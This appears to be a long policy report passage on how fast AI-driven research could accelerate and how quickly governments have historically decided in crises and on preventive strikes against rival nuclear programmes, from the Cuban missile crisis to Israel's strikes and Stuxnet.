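The return to research takes into account that ideas get harder to find. If it is above one, each round of progress speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. If it is below one, progress slows again unless someone adds more people or chips. Fully automating research is therefore not enough to cause an intelligence explosion, contrary to what the mathematician I. J. Good assumed in 1965.

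The condition can also hold for a time and then fail. AI may be good at improving one part of the process but poor at improving another, which then limits overall progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think such temporary growth spurts are likely. If a spurt ended before the leader reached the dangerous threshold, it would help followers, who could go through the same spurt after the leader had slowed down.

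The acceleration might also be narrow. AI improves most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making algorithms more efficient, writing code and parts of mathematics. Skills that matter in the wider economy may lag. A government interested in action against rivals would probably get help with breaking into computers early, because a program can check whether an attack worked, and help with judging a rival's intentions later.

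### How fast is AI-driven research in 2026?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, states that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. It also states that no system can yet design and build its successor alone, and that such a system is not inevitable. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures.

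AI seems to have had a moderate effect on the pace of research so far, and doing a quarter of the work does not mean it makes research a quarter faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic described its internal research in its August Risk Report as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. At the time, Claude wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and tools.

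Much of the explanation is probably that writing code was only one of the things holding research up. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the steps that don't get faster limit how much the whole process can speed up. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the whole can run at most ten times as fast, even if the rest takes no time. For the fivefold pace in the toy model, at most a fifth of the work could stay at human speed. Anthropic does not expect the trend to stall, because it sees no flattening so far. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes more doubtful views from Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks", and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found some marketing in Anthropic's account as well as sincere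 belief.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration from AI doing AI research becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research and development by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is about 9%, which is below that threshold, but they also see ample evidence that the effect has been increasing recently.

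Both percentages are uncertain. At the index's recent rise of 14 points a year, 9% a point would compound to more than a threefold gain in productivity within a year. That is hard to reconcile with research at Anthropic having sped up less than twofold, unless much of the gain went into tasks that were not holding research up. The 9% is based on the speed-up that engineers report and may well be too high. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a note in which two of the paper's authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but find no overwhelming evidence for any of them and conclude that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

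Governments might not notice when AI self-improvement begins to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* describes the process with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles, and below one its effect dies away. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a new generation of AI every three months, for example, the effect of an improvement would take about a year to double. Progress could therefore look ordinary for months after the number passed one. Rapid progress can also have other causes, such as more chips, so speed alone is a poor sign that the number has passed one.

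There is little sign yet that AI-driven research is pulling the leaders away from the rest. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), four American companies were still almost level in a ranking based on users' votes in March 2026, and the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024. But March was early to look for this effect, since almost all of the rise in Anthropic's index came after February.

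If AI only doubled the pace from here, the lead would change much less than in the fivefold case. A follower now 6.5 months behind would cross the threshold 3.25 months after the leader if both doubled their pace, and 9.5 months after if only the leader doubled its pace, for the three months before it crossed. A lead of 3.25 months seems more likely over a second American laboratory. The lead over a Chinese laboratory with far fewer chips would probably be longer than that, provided nobody stole the weights.

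## How fast do governments decide in an acute crisis?

If a rival's AI project were only a few weeks behind the leader, a government that wanted to stop that project would have to decide about as fast as governments do in their most urgent military crises. The best documented of these is probably the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and imposed a naval blockade to get them out. President John F. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, so historians can follow much of the decision hour by hour.

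### How long the missiles went unnoticed

The Soviet Union sent the missiles to Cuba hidden in cargo ships, and the first arrived by mid-September. American intelligence had noticed a Soviet military build-up on the island in early August, but not the missiles. John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), suspected they were coming. In a memorandum of 17 October, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume XI*, he wrote that he had predicted them in at least a dozen reports since August. His own analysts disagreed, and on 19 September the intelligence agencies' joint estimate judged that Moscow was unlikely to risk sending missiles.

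Officials also feared that Cuba's new anti-aircraft missiles would shoot down a U-2, an American spy plane. From early September, they kept U-2s away from the part of western Cuba where Soviet troops were building launch sites, and bad weather then added more days of delay. When a U-2 crossed the area on 14 October, analysts took only a day to find the ballistic missiles in its photographs. Kennedy heard the news on the morning of 16 October. He met his advisers at 11:50, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*.

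Recognition therefore took two days from the photographs, but about a month from the arrival of the first missiles. The month is the better figure for the timing test because the danger began when the missiles arrived. McCone's reports also show that a warning achieves little until decision-makers accept it. He was right and he ran the CIA, but the government wasn't convinced until it had photographic evidence.

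### From an air strike to a blockade

The president and his advisers had a deadline from their first meeting. According to the transcript published by Alpha History, McCone's deputy, General Marshall Carter, said the missiles could well be operational within two weeks, after which they could be fired at very little notice.

Kennedy's first inclination was to bomb. According to the transcript published by the JFK Library, he said towards the end of the meeting that the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles, but he left open whether to attack airfields as well, or to invade. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told him that an air strike could begin within hours if necessary, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would prefer a few days. An invasion could follow about a week later. If Kennedy had given the order at the meeting, the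 first bombs might have fallen within a day or two of his learning about the missiles.

The advisers divided up the work. Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, describe how the Pentagon left to analyse a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion. The State Department was to study how the government could act promptly without surprising its allies and losing their support. That evening, McNamara described a course between diplomacy and bombing, in which the United States would openly watch Cuba and stop more offensive weapons from entering.

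Officials quickly put options in writing. The documents listed in the State Department's *October 1962* include five courses of action from the Joint Chiefs, dated 17 October, and a nine-page paper on invasion from the next day. By then, Kennedy and many of his advisers were leaning towards a blockade, according to an article on the History News Network. They saw it as a limited first step that would give the Soviets time to reconsider.

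A blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and Soviet crews could use the time to finish work on them. But an air strike had worse problems. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, the bombs would kill Soviet soldiers, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might respond by seizing West Berlin. Some advisers also thought that a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor. That argument moved even General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to a participant quoted in The New York Review of Books, he then recommended giving the Cubans 24 hours' notice before bombing.

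Kennedy could still order an air strike if a blockade failed, but he could not undo an air strike. He chose the blockade on Saturday, 20 October. The next morning, the general who would have commanded the air strike told Kennedy he could not guarantee that it would destroy all the missiles. On the evening of 22 October, Kennedy announced the blockade on television, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war.

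### What secrecy allowed

The public did not know about the missiles for six days. Kennedy kept to his announced schedule and hosted a formal lunch on the first day. On 18 October, he received the Soviet foreign minister without mentioning the missiles. On the 19th, he went campaigning in the Midwest, then pretended to have a cold so he could return to Washington. Secrecy let his advisers change their minds without looking weak and think about how the crisis might end before they started it. Notes published by the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that collects declassified documents, show that the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, was writing about a possible final agreement as early as 18 October.

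The secret would probably not have lasted much longer. By 21 October, reporters in Washington had worked out much of the story, and Kennedy personally asked their newspapers to hold it back.

Allies learned of the plan late and had no real say in it. Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, on 21 October. His envoy Dean Acheson briefed the French president, Charles de Gaulle, on 22 October, a few hours before the speech. The Organization of American States, the regional body of the Americas, endorsed the quarantine on 23 October, according to the Dickinson College timeline. Kennedy signed the proclamation that evening, and it took effect at ten the next morning. On 28 October, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

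By these dates, Kennedy took four days to choose the blockade and seven to sign a binding order. Execution took 15 hours, measured to when the quarantine came into force, or a little under five days, measured to when Khrushchev gave way. A week is fast for a decision that could have led to nuclear war. But the shortest window in the toy model is about nine days, so a government as quick as Kennedy's would have only about two days left for its action to work, even if it recognised the danger at once.

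The United States also missed its own deadline. By 27 October, a day before Khrushchev's announcement, the CIA judged that all 24 launchers for medium-range missiles were operational. Kennedy still succeeded because the missiles had not been fired and the Soviets could take them home. A government could not count on late action working against a rival's AI. If the system could cause a catastrophe as soon as it ran, acting even a day late might not prevent it.

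### Would a decision in one day have been worse?

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, described the Cuban missile crisis in his memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969). He wrote that if the group advising the president had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a quite different course with far greater risks. The Belfer Center's *Fifty Years After Cuban Missile Crisis* considers the same possibility with a limit of 48 hours. It quotes a draft speech in which the president would have announced that the Air Force had already bombed the missile sites.

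Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, is an imperfect source. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic picture of his role to the memoir, and the tapes are less flattering. On 18 October, he asked scornfully whether a blockade had ever brought anybody down, and a day later he argued that it would be better to eliminate the threat now because the risks would be greater in future. One of the first historians to hear the recordings wrote on the History News Network that the first meeting shook his assumption that *Thirteen Days* was accurate.

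This casts much more doubt on Robert Kennedy's account of himself than on his point about time. The recording of the first day supports that point, since the president then expected to order an air strike, but it doesn't prove it. A one-day limit might have pushed the president towards a private warning to Khrushchev instead, and nobody knows whether an air strike would have started a wider war.

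More discussion also could not make up for missing intelligence. American analysts first spotted launchers for short-range nuclear missiles in Cuba on 25 October. American policymakers did not learn until 1992 that the warheads had been on the island too, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The advisers who spent days weighing an invasion therefore did not know that the defenders might respond with nuclear weapons.

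Robert Kennedy argued on 19 October that waiting would make later action more dangerous. His argument also deserves more credit than it usually gets, because the missiles did become operational while the government was deliberating. A rival's AI would also improve during deliberation, perhaps quickly, so each extra day of thought would add danger as well as bring benefits.

### How routines shaped the options

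The best-known analysis of the Cuban missile crisis is *Essence of Decision* (1971), by the political scientist Graham Allison. He argued that explaining a government's actions as if it were one person pursuing a goal, as people usually do, leaves out much of what happened. A government is also made up of large organisations that follow established procedures, and leaders mostly choose among the things these organisations already know how to do. Its decisions also come out of bargaining between officials with different interests.

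The air strike is Allison's clearest example of the effect of routines. Kennedy's advisers had in mind a small, precise attack on the missiles. The Air Force started from an existing plan for war with Cuba, which also covered airfields and air defences, and proposed hundreds of sorties. It also classed the missiles as mobile, so it could not promise that they would all still be where the photographs had shown them. According to Allison, experts studied the missiles' mobility more closely in the second week and concluded that Soviet crews could not move them that quickly. This made a small air strike look more feasible, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade.

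Allison found the same pattern in how the US government discovered the launch sites. He attributed part of the delay before the flight of 14 October to a dispute between the CIA and the Air Force over whose pilot should fly the plane. Each organisation had reason to press its claim, but the dispute took days while the launch sites were being built.

Historians have since challenged some of his details, including his account of where the Navy drew the quarantine line, but his main point holds up well. Existing military plans both helped and constrained Kennedy. He could move fast because the armed forces had been planning for a war with Cuba for months. On 2 October, McNamara had given the Joint Chiefs a list of situations that might call for military action there, including the arrival of Soviet offensive weapons. The Marines were about to practise overthrowing an imaginary dictator called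 Ortsac, "Castro" spelled backwards. But the same plans made large attacks easy to propose and small ones hard. If a government's only finished plan against a foreign AI project were to bomb the data centre, a president with a week to decide would probably have to choose between bombing it and improvising.

### Korea in days, nuclear launch in minutes

President Harry Truman moved faster in June 1950. News that North Korea had invaded the South reached Washington on the evening of Saturday, 24 June, within hours of the attack. Truman authorised air and naval support for South Korea about two days later, on Monday evening, and approved the first combat troops for the front early on Friday. Those troops badly lost their first battle on 5 July.

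Truman managed this without a plan to defend South Korea. In January, Secretary of State Acheson had publicly left the country outside the line that American forces would hold in the Pacific. But Truman had four divisions on occupation duty in Japan, and ships and aircraft in the region. Having forces close by seems to have mattered more for a quick start than having a plan. The lack of preparation showed afterwards, when the first troops met North Korean tanks that most of their weapons could not stop.

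The lower limit for a decision in an acute crisis is a few minutes. A nuclear missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine off the coast could arrive much sooner. If the president wanted to fire American land-based missiles before they were hit, detecting the attack, checking the warning and passing on the order would take up most of that time.

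In his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), the former CIA director Robert Gates describes a false alarm under President Jimmy Carter. At three in the morning, a military aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and reported that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The aide then called back and raised the number to 2,200. Just before Brzezinski was going to phone Carter, the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

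A launch decision can take minutes because people did almost all the work years earlier. They chose the targets, wrote the orders, trained the crews and gave the president sole authority to launch. The president would only have to pick from a short list of prepared options. The false alarm also shows how much the arrangement depends on the warning being right, since nobody would have time to discuss whether it was.

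| Decision | Recognition | Decision time | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of Cuba, 1962 | About a month from the first missiles, two days from the photographs | Four days to choose, seven to sign | 15 hours to come into force, almost five days to Khrushchev's withdrawal |
| Air and naval support for South Korea, 1950 | Hours | Two days | About a day to the first air combat |
| Ground troops for South Korea, 1950 | Hours | Between five and six days | Five days to the first battle |
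| Nuclear retaliation | Minutes | Minutes | About half an hour for a land-based missile |

These cases may be famous partly because the leaders acted so quickly and dramatically. A fairer estimate needs many crises, including forgotten ones.

### What the crisis dataset measures

The largest collection of crisis records is the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project. Its *Version 16* covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021, with one record for each state that took part in each crisis, 1,131 in all. One variable is the number of days between the trigger of the crisis and the state's major response.

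Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, count a state's response time from the day its leaders perceive the trigger, which researchers establish from diaries, memoirs and speeches. The count ends on the day the leaders formulate the response that best captures the main thrust of their behaviour. If that day is unknown, researchers use the day the state carried out the response, and if an exact date is missing, they use the closest approximation. The day of the trigger counts as day 1, so a same-day response has the value 1 rather than 0.

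Brecher and Wilkenfeld name the quarantine as the major American response in 1962. Counting from 16 October, the value would be 5 if Kennedy formulated the response on the 20th, when he chose the quarantine, and 7 if on the 22nd, when he announced it. At the fast end, Guinea fought back and appealed to the United Nations for troops on the day mercenaries invaded in November 1970, which gives a value of 1.

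A median of all the cases in the public file would be a poor guide to how fast a state could act against a foreign AI project. Timing starts when leaders perceive the crisis, so it leaves out most of recognition time, including the month in which nobody in Washington knew about the missiles in Cuba. It can also stop well before the legal authorisation that ends decision time in this report.

The major responses also vary, from protests and embargoes to troop movements and full-scale attacks, and the dataset includes a code for doing nothing. A foreign ministry can issue a protest in an afternoon. Many states in the data were responding to an attack or a border clash, where soldiers may return fire before the cabinet meets.

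The most serious problem with the ICB data is its definition of a crisis. The dataset includes a state only if its leaders perceived a threat to basic values, a high probability of military hostilities and a limited time to respond. It therefore leaves out every government that faced a growing danger but felt no deadline. A government watching a rival's AI project might well be in that position, so ICB response times may overstate how fast it would act.

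A more useful figure would come from the cases in which an intelligence report or a new weapon triggered the crisis and the state took military measures before anyone had attacked it. The Cuban missile crisis is one of these. Brecher and Wilkenfeld date a similar trigger to 16 September 1970, when American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba. The national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, confronted the Soviet ambassador nine days later, on 25 September, although that response was only diplomatic.

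*Timing Is Everything* (Klinenberg, 2025) uses records at five-minute intervals of the violence between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017. Each side usually responded to an attack within a day, though the response time varied, and the violence tended to last only a few days. A standard statistical model fitted to daily totals instead showed responses drawn out over nearly 40 days, so the method can matter as much as the data. The two sides had traded fire for years, sometimes many times a day, and probably had little left to decide about each exchange.

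Researchers have not settled on a good way to compare decision speeds even for international organisations, whose meetings and votes leave a clearer record than a president's private deliberations. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* notes that effective tools for this are lacking and proposes a three-stage model. The first two stages are the time to recognise a crisis and the time to decide.

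### Why these decisions were fast

In Cuba, in Korea and in the attacks of September 2001, something happened that nobody in the government could explain away. Advisers could dispute McCone's warnings about Cuba, but the photographs left very little room for argument, and after 16 October they disagreed about what to do rather than about whether the missiles existed. *International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process*, an analysis of 895 ICB cases, also suggests that the triggering event matters a great deal. Democracies and non-democracies behaved similarly in the early stages of a crisis, and differences appeared only over the crisis as a whole. The study does not measure speed, but it gives some reason to doubt that an authoritarian government would react much faster than a democratic one.

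A rival's AI project might never produce such an event. A laboratory can cross a dangerous threshold without any change visible to satellites, and test scores have wide margins of error. The clearest evidence might come from the leading developer, if it could show officials what its own system can do and explain how soon the rival would match it. But the developer's commercial interest in the answer would give officials a reason to doubt it.

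Both presidents also had forces nearby. The Navy could begin stopping ships within hours of the order because its ships were already at sea near Cuba, and aircraft based in Japan could reach Korea. The equivalent for action against a data centre deep inside another country would be access to the centre's computer networks that an intelligence agency had already gained. If the agency had to start looking for a way in after the president decided, a quick decision would save much less time.

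Authority may be the easiest condition to meet, at least in the United States. Kennedy and Truman consulted many people, but neither needed anyone's consent to act. The allies learned of the quarantine only after Kennedy had chosen it, and Truman sent troops to Korea without asking Congress for a declaration of war. A president could probably order a covert operation against a foreign AI project without anyone's consent too. Bombing a project that had not attacked anyone would be much harder to justify. Truman was responding to an invasion, and Kennedy rejected a surprise attack even on missiles that could reach American cities.

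## How long have governments taken over preventive attacks on a rival's programme?

Truman and Kennedy were responding to something an opponent had already done. A foreign AI developer would have attacked nobody and might not intend to. The danger would be months or years away, experts would disagree about when it would arrive, and a government that wanted to prevent it would have to decide for itself when to act. States have faced this problem before with other countries' nuclear programmes.

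Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries that had no nuclear weapons. Most of them are little help in measuring decision time, because the two sides were already at war and had therefore already decided to use force. British commandos set out to attack a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942, Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi plants in 1991. Fuhrmann's survey predates the attacks on Iran in 2025 and includes only two raids that he describes as bolts from the blue, both by Israel.

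### Two reactors

France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor in November 1975. By 1977, Israel was worried enough to ask Iran, then a friendly state, about joint strikes on Iraqi nuclear sites, but Iran was not interested. In April 1979, saboteurs widely assumed to be Israeli blew up parts of the reactor in a French warehouse. Iranian jets bombed the site, known as Osirak, in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran, and did little damage. The Israeli cabinet approved an air strike in principle a month later, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981.

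The authorisation therefore came about five years after the French sale, and the attack seven months after that. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had planned to strike in May but postponed the attack after the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, learned of the plan and wrote to him objecting. Begin could not wait long, because the reactor was due to start up later that year and bombing it after that might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

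The second case was much quicker. In March 2007, Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs from a Syrian official's computer. The photographs showed a reactor under construction at al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. Israel shared its evidence with Washington in April. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert later asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, but Bush refused in July. Israel's security cabinet authorised an attack on 5 September, and aircraft destroyed the building that night, six months after the agents copied the photographs.

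Bush had the same evidence. In a passage of his memoir that Fuhrmann quotes, he wrote that the Air Force could destroy the target easily, but that "bombing a sovereign country with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback". American intelligence agencies were sure that the building was a reactor but much less sure that it belonged to a weapons programme, and Bush had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist. Washington had time to attack but was unwilling to do so. Few leaders condemned Israel's attack, and Syria did not retaliate, though an American attack might have had a worse reception.

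Both Israeli strikes came shortly before the reactor could start. A government that knows its deadline has good reasons to wait, since diplomacy or sabotage may work, or the other side may fail by itself. The five years before the Osirak decision therefore reflect how much time Israel had as well as how much it needed. The six months in 2007 are probably closer to the time a determined government needs, at least against a single building within reach of its air force.

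### Sabotage and bombs in Iran

An Iranian opposition group revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the Bush administration and Israel began planning a cyberattack on the plant in 2006. Neither government has acknowledged the operation. The attack used Stuxnet, malicious software that changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until they broke. An early version was circulating by November 2007. Later versions probably wrecked about a thousand centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and security researchers discovered the software in June 2010.

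Developing a way to attack took up much of this time. The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so someone had to carry the software in. Sanger reported that the Americans first tested the attack on a copy of part of the plant, which they built with centrifuges of the same type that Libya had given up. If his dates are right, planning for Stuxnet began about four years after Natanz was exposed, and the attack took between one and four more years to have an effect. It only delayed Iran, which replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

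Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that in November 2024 he had ordered preparations for an attack the following April, which he then postponed. On 19 June, the White House announced that President Donald Trump would decide within two weeks whether the United States would join. He decided in about two days, and on 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped very heavy bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

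Those two days are misleading because they leave out years of preparation. Western leaders had publicly exposed Fordow in September 2009, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the attack that two specialists had studied the site for about 15 years. The bombs, the aircraft and the plan existed before Trump had to decide whether to attack.

The 22 years before Israel attacked are also a poor measure of how long it took to decide, because Israeli and American leaders discussed bombing Iran for most of that period and repeatedly concluded that the likely consequences were too serious. Fuhrmann mentions the fear that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and lists six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy. By late 2024, Israel had badly weakened Iran's air defences and Hezbollah, Iran's ally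 in Lebanon, so an attack looked less dangerous. Faster procedures would not have brought that change about any sooner. After the strikes, estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months to about two years, and inspectors could no longer account for its stock of highly enriched uranium.

### Four years with the only bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Bostrom's list of technology races records this as a 49-month lead. It was several times longer than any current lead in AI, but the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet programme.

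The obvious explanation is that Americans did not want to start a war. The military historian Gentile describes how preventive war, meaning a strike on an enemy that seemed to be preparing a strategic air attack, became a widespread idea after 1945. It went against a powerful American ideal of never striking first, so leaders often argued for it in veiled terms. Those who spoke plainly risked punishment. In 1950, the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, after he publicly advocated preventive war.

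But the American atomic force was also much weaker than the word "monopoly" suggests. As late as 1948 the United States had fewer than 100 bombs, each about as powerful as those used on Japan, and relatively slow propeller-driven bombers to carry them. A committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Mass production of the weapons began only after 1950, when the monopoly had already ended. Allowing for the time needed to build a usable force, the window for an attack was far shorter than 49 months, and there may have been none for a war meant to disarm the Soviet Union.

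The US government also misjudged how long it had. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. The first Soviet test came almost four years before that date, and an American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of it a few days later. A president who had relied on the CIA's estimate to time a preventive attack would have acted too late.

One advantage for the leader is that AI should go from invention to large-scale use much faster than the bomb did, because a developer can copy a finished model in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow. This helps with operations that mainly need computing power, such as breaking into networks, but much less with those that need aircraft.

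### The decision not to strike China

The best-documented decision about a preventive attack ended in inaction. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified American records to reconstruct how two presidents dealt with China's nuclear programme before its first test.

Mao Zedong authorised China's nuclear weapons programme in January 1955. American aircraft photographed the enrichment plant at Lanzhou in September 1959, and in December 1960 American intelligence analysts confirmed that the programme existed and judged 1963 the most probable year for a first test. Kennedy raised the matter with Khrushchev at their June 1961 summit, without success. Officials wrote papers on the problem for the next year and a half, but no one produced a thorough analysis.

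Serious pressure to act began on 10 January 1963, when McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the CIA's director, McCone, that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable and that the United States should be ready to act. In February, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs how to make China sign a test ban treaty. On 29 April they listed sabotage and invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, naval blockades, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air attacks on nuclear facilities and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But the covering memo called overt force unrealistic. China might sign and then cheat, and an American attack without Soviet approval could easily escalate.

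In July 1963 Kennedy therefore instructed his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant military force. William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later recalled Kennedy musing about an "anonymous airplane" that would take out the Chinese plants. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reports that Foster had also raised the idea of an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing. Khrushchev was not interested, and told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb.

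Planning went on without him. On 31 July, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan for a conventional air attack, which they completed four and a half months later, in mid-December. The plan needed so many sorties that the Chiefs suggested looking at a nuclear attack as well. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington and proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes could really carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without being shot down by the Chinese. He did not want to repeat the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, but the two governments agreed to set up a group to study attacks by Nationalist teams.

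Meanwhile, a State Department planner named Robert Johnson was studying how much harm a Chinese bomb would do, a question everyone else had skipped. He argued that American nuclear superiority would keep China cautious and that the balance of power in Asia would hardly change. In April 1964, he finished a second study, on direct action. He concluded that an air attack would need too many sorties, American intelligence might not know all the targets, China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and success would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. He thought a covert raid was the most politically feasible option, but even that only as a response to Chinese aggression.

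On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it would be better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to launch an unprovoked American attack. Johnson approved this the same day, along with another approach to Moscow, which the Soviet ambassador turned down on 25 September. China tested its bomb on 16 October, a month after the decision.

The decision came 20 months after Bundy's conversation with McCone and three years and nine months after the December 1960 estimate. President Johnson wanted no confrontation with China and was campaigning as the peace candidate, and by then the State Department had made a good case that the danger was tolerable. These reasons, rather than a lack of time, led to the decision. Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, since China behaved as cautiously as Robert Johnson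 had predicted, though nobody can know what an attack would have led to.

A willing government might still have been too late. American analysts assumed throughout that China's first bomb would use plutonium. They thought Baotou housed a plutonium reactor, but the plant there made uranium compounds. The most important plant, at Lanzhou, produced its first weapons-grade uranium by mid-January 1964, four and a half months before Robert Johnson described it as incomplete and possibly incapable of completion. Chinese workers assembled a complete test device on 19 August. An attack authorised on 15 September would have had to find and destroy that device, and a commando raid on Baotou would have hit the wrong target.

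Satellite photographs showed a tower at the Lop Nur test site in August, but the date of the test remained uncertain. The CIA's analysts concluded that the site would be ready within two months but expected the test after the end of the year, because they thought China lacked plutonium. In mid-September, McCone, who had been right about Cuba, told NATO to expect a test within 60 days. On 15 October, the day before China tested, CIA scientists accepted that it could test at any time but estimated that it would do so in the next six to eight months.

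Suppose China had needed only six and a half months from January 1963, about as long as the usual estimate of the American lead in AI. The deadline would have fallen in late July, while Harriman was in Moscow. The Joint Chiefs would have had no attack plan, because the Pentagon had not yet asked for one, and Robert Johnson's study would have existed only as a long draft. Kennedy would have had to decide from his own alarm and a list of options. This comparison is more worrying than the actual 20 months, because Washington spent much of that time finding out that its first reaction was mistaken.

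### Comparing the cases

| Case | First solid evidence | Authorisation | Action | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Osirak | November 1975 | October 1980 | June 1981 | Will, while other methods seemed possible |
| Israel, al Kibar | March 2007 | September 2007 | Same night | None for long |
| United States, al Kibar | April 2007 | Refused in July 2007 | None | Will |
| Stuxnet | August 2002 | 2006, reportedly | 2007 to 2010 | Means |
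| Israel, Iran | August 2002 | Order to prepare in November 2024 | June 2025 | Will and means |
| United States, Fordow | September 2009 | June 2025 | About a day later | Will |
| United States, Soviet bomb | 1945 | Never | None | Means and will |
| United States, Chinese bomb | December 1960 | Rejected in September 1964 | None | Will |

The first column is the least certain. In 1975 Israel was worried about a sale but had no proof of a weapons programme, and a stricter standard would shorten the Osirak case by several years. The dates for Stuxnet come from press reports and analysis of the software.

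No government that wanted to attack in the eight cases ran out of time before it could authorise the attack. This is only limited reassurance, because nearly all of them had years. Israel's attack on al Kibar was the only one that came six months after solid evidence, and Israel had a single target in a hostile neighbouring country and an air force that had carried out such an attack before.

Governments also do not always carry out the attacks they authorise. Fuhrmann writes that India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a preventive strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but that India called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared international condemnation. A dataset that measured time only up to her approval would count this as a success.

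### Do governments use their windows?

Political scientists have asked more generally whether a temporary advantage leads states to attack. Richard Ned Lebow took up the question in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), when American strategists feared a "window of vulnerability" in which the Soviet Union could destroy their land-based missiles. He was sceptical, because states let many such opportunities pass. Germany before the First World War shows why the question is hard to settle. Germany did not attack in 1905, when France's ally Russia had just lost a war to Japan. In 1914, some German leaders did want war before Russia grew stronger, although their chances were worse by then. The prospect of losing their advantage seems to have influenced them, but it can't explain why Germany passed up the better opportunity in 1905.

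In *Preventive War and US Foreign Policy*, the historian Trachtenberg (2014) argues that preventive thinking was already common in American policy early in the Cold War. His argument contradicts critics who called it a radical break with tradition when the Bush administration announced, after the attacks of September 2001, that it might strike threats before they fully formed. The records on China support him. They are also compatible with Lebow's conclusion, because American officials considered preventive attacks much more often than presidents ordered them.

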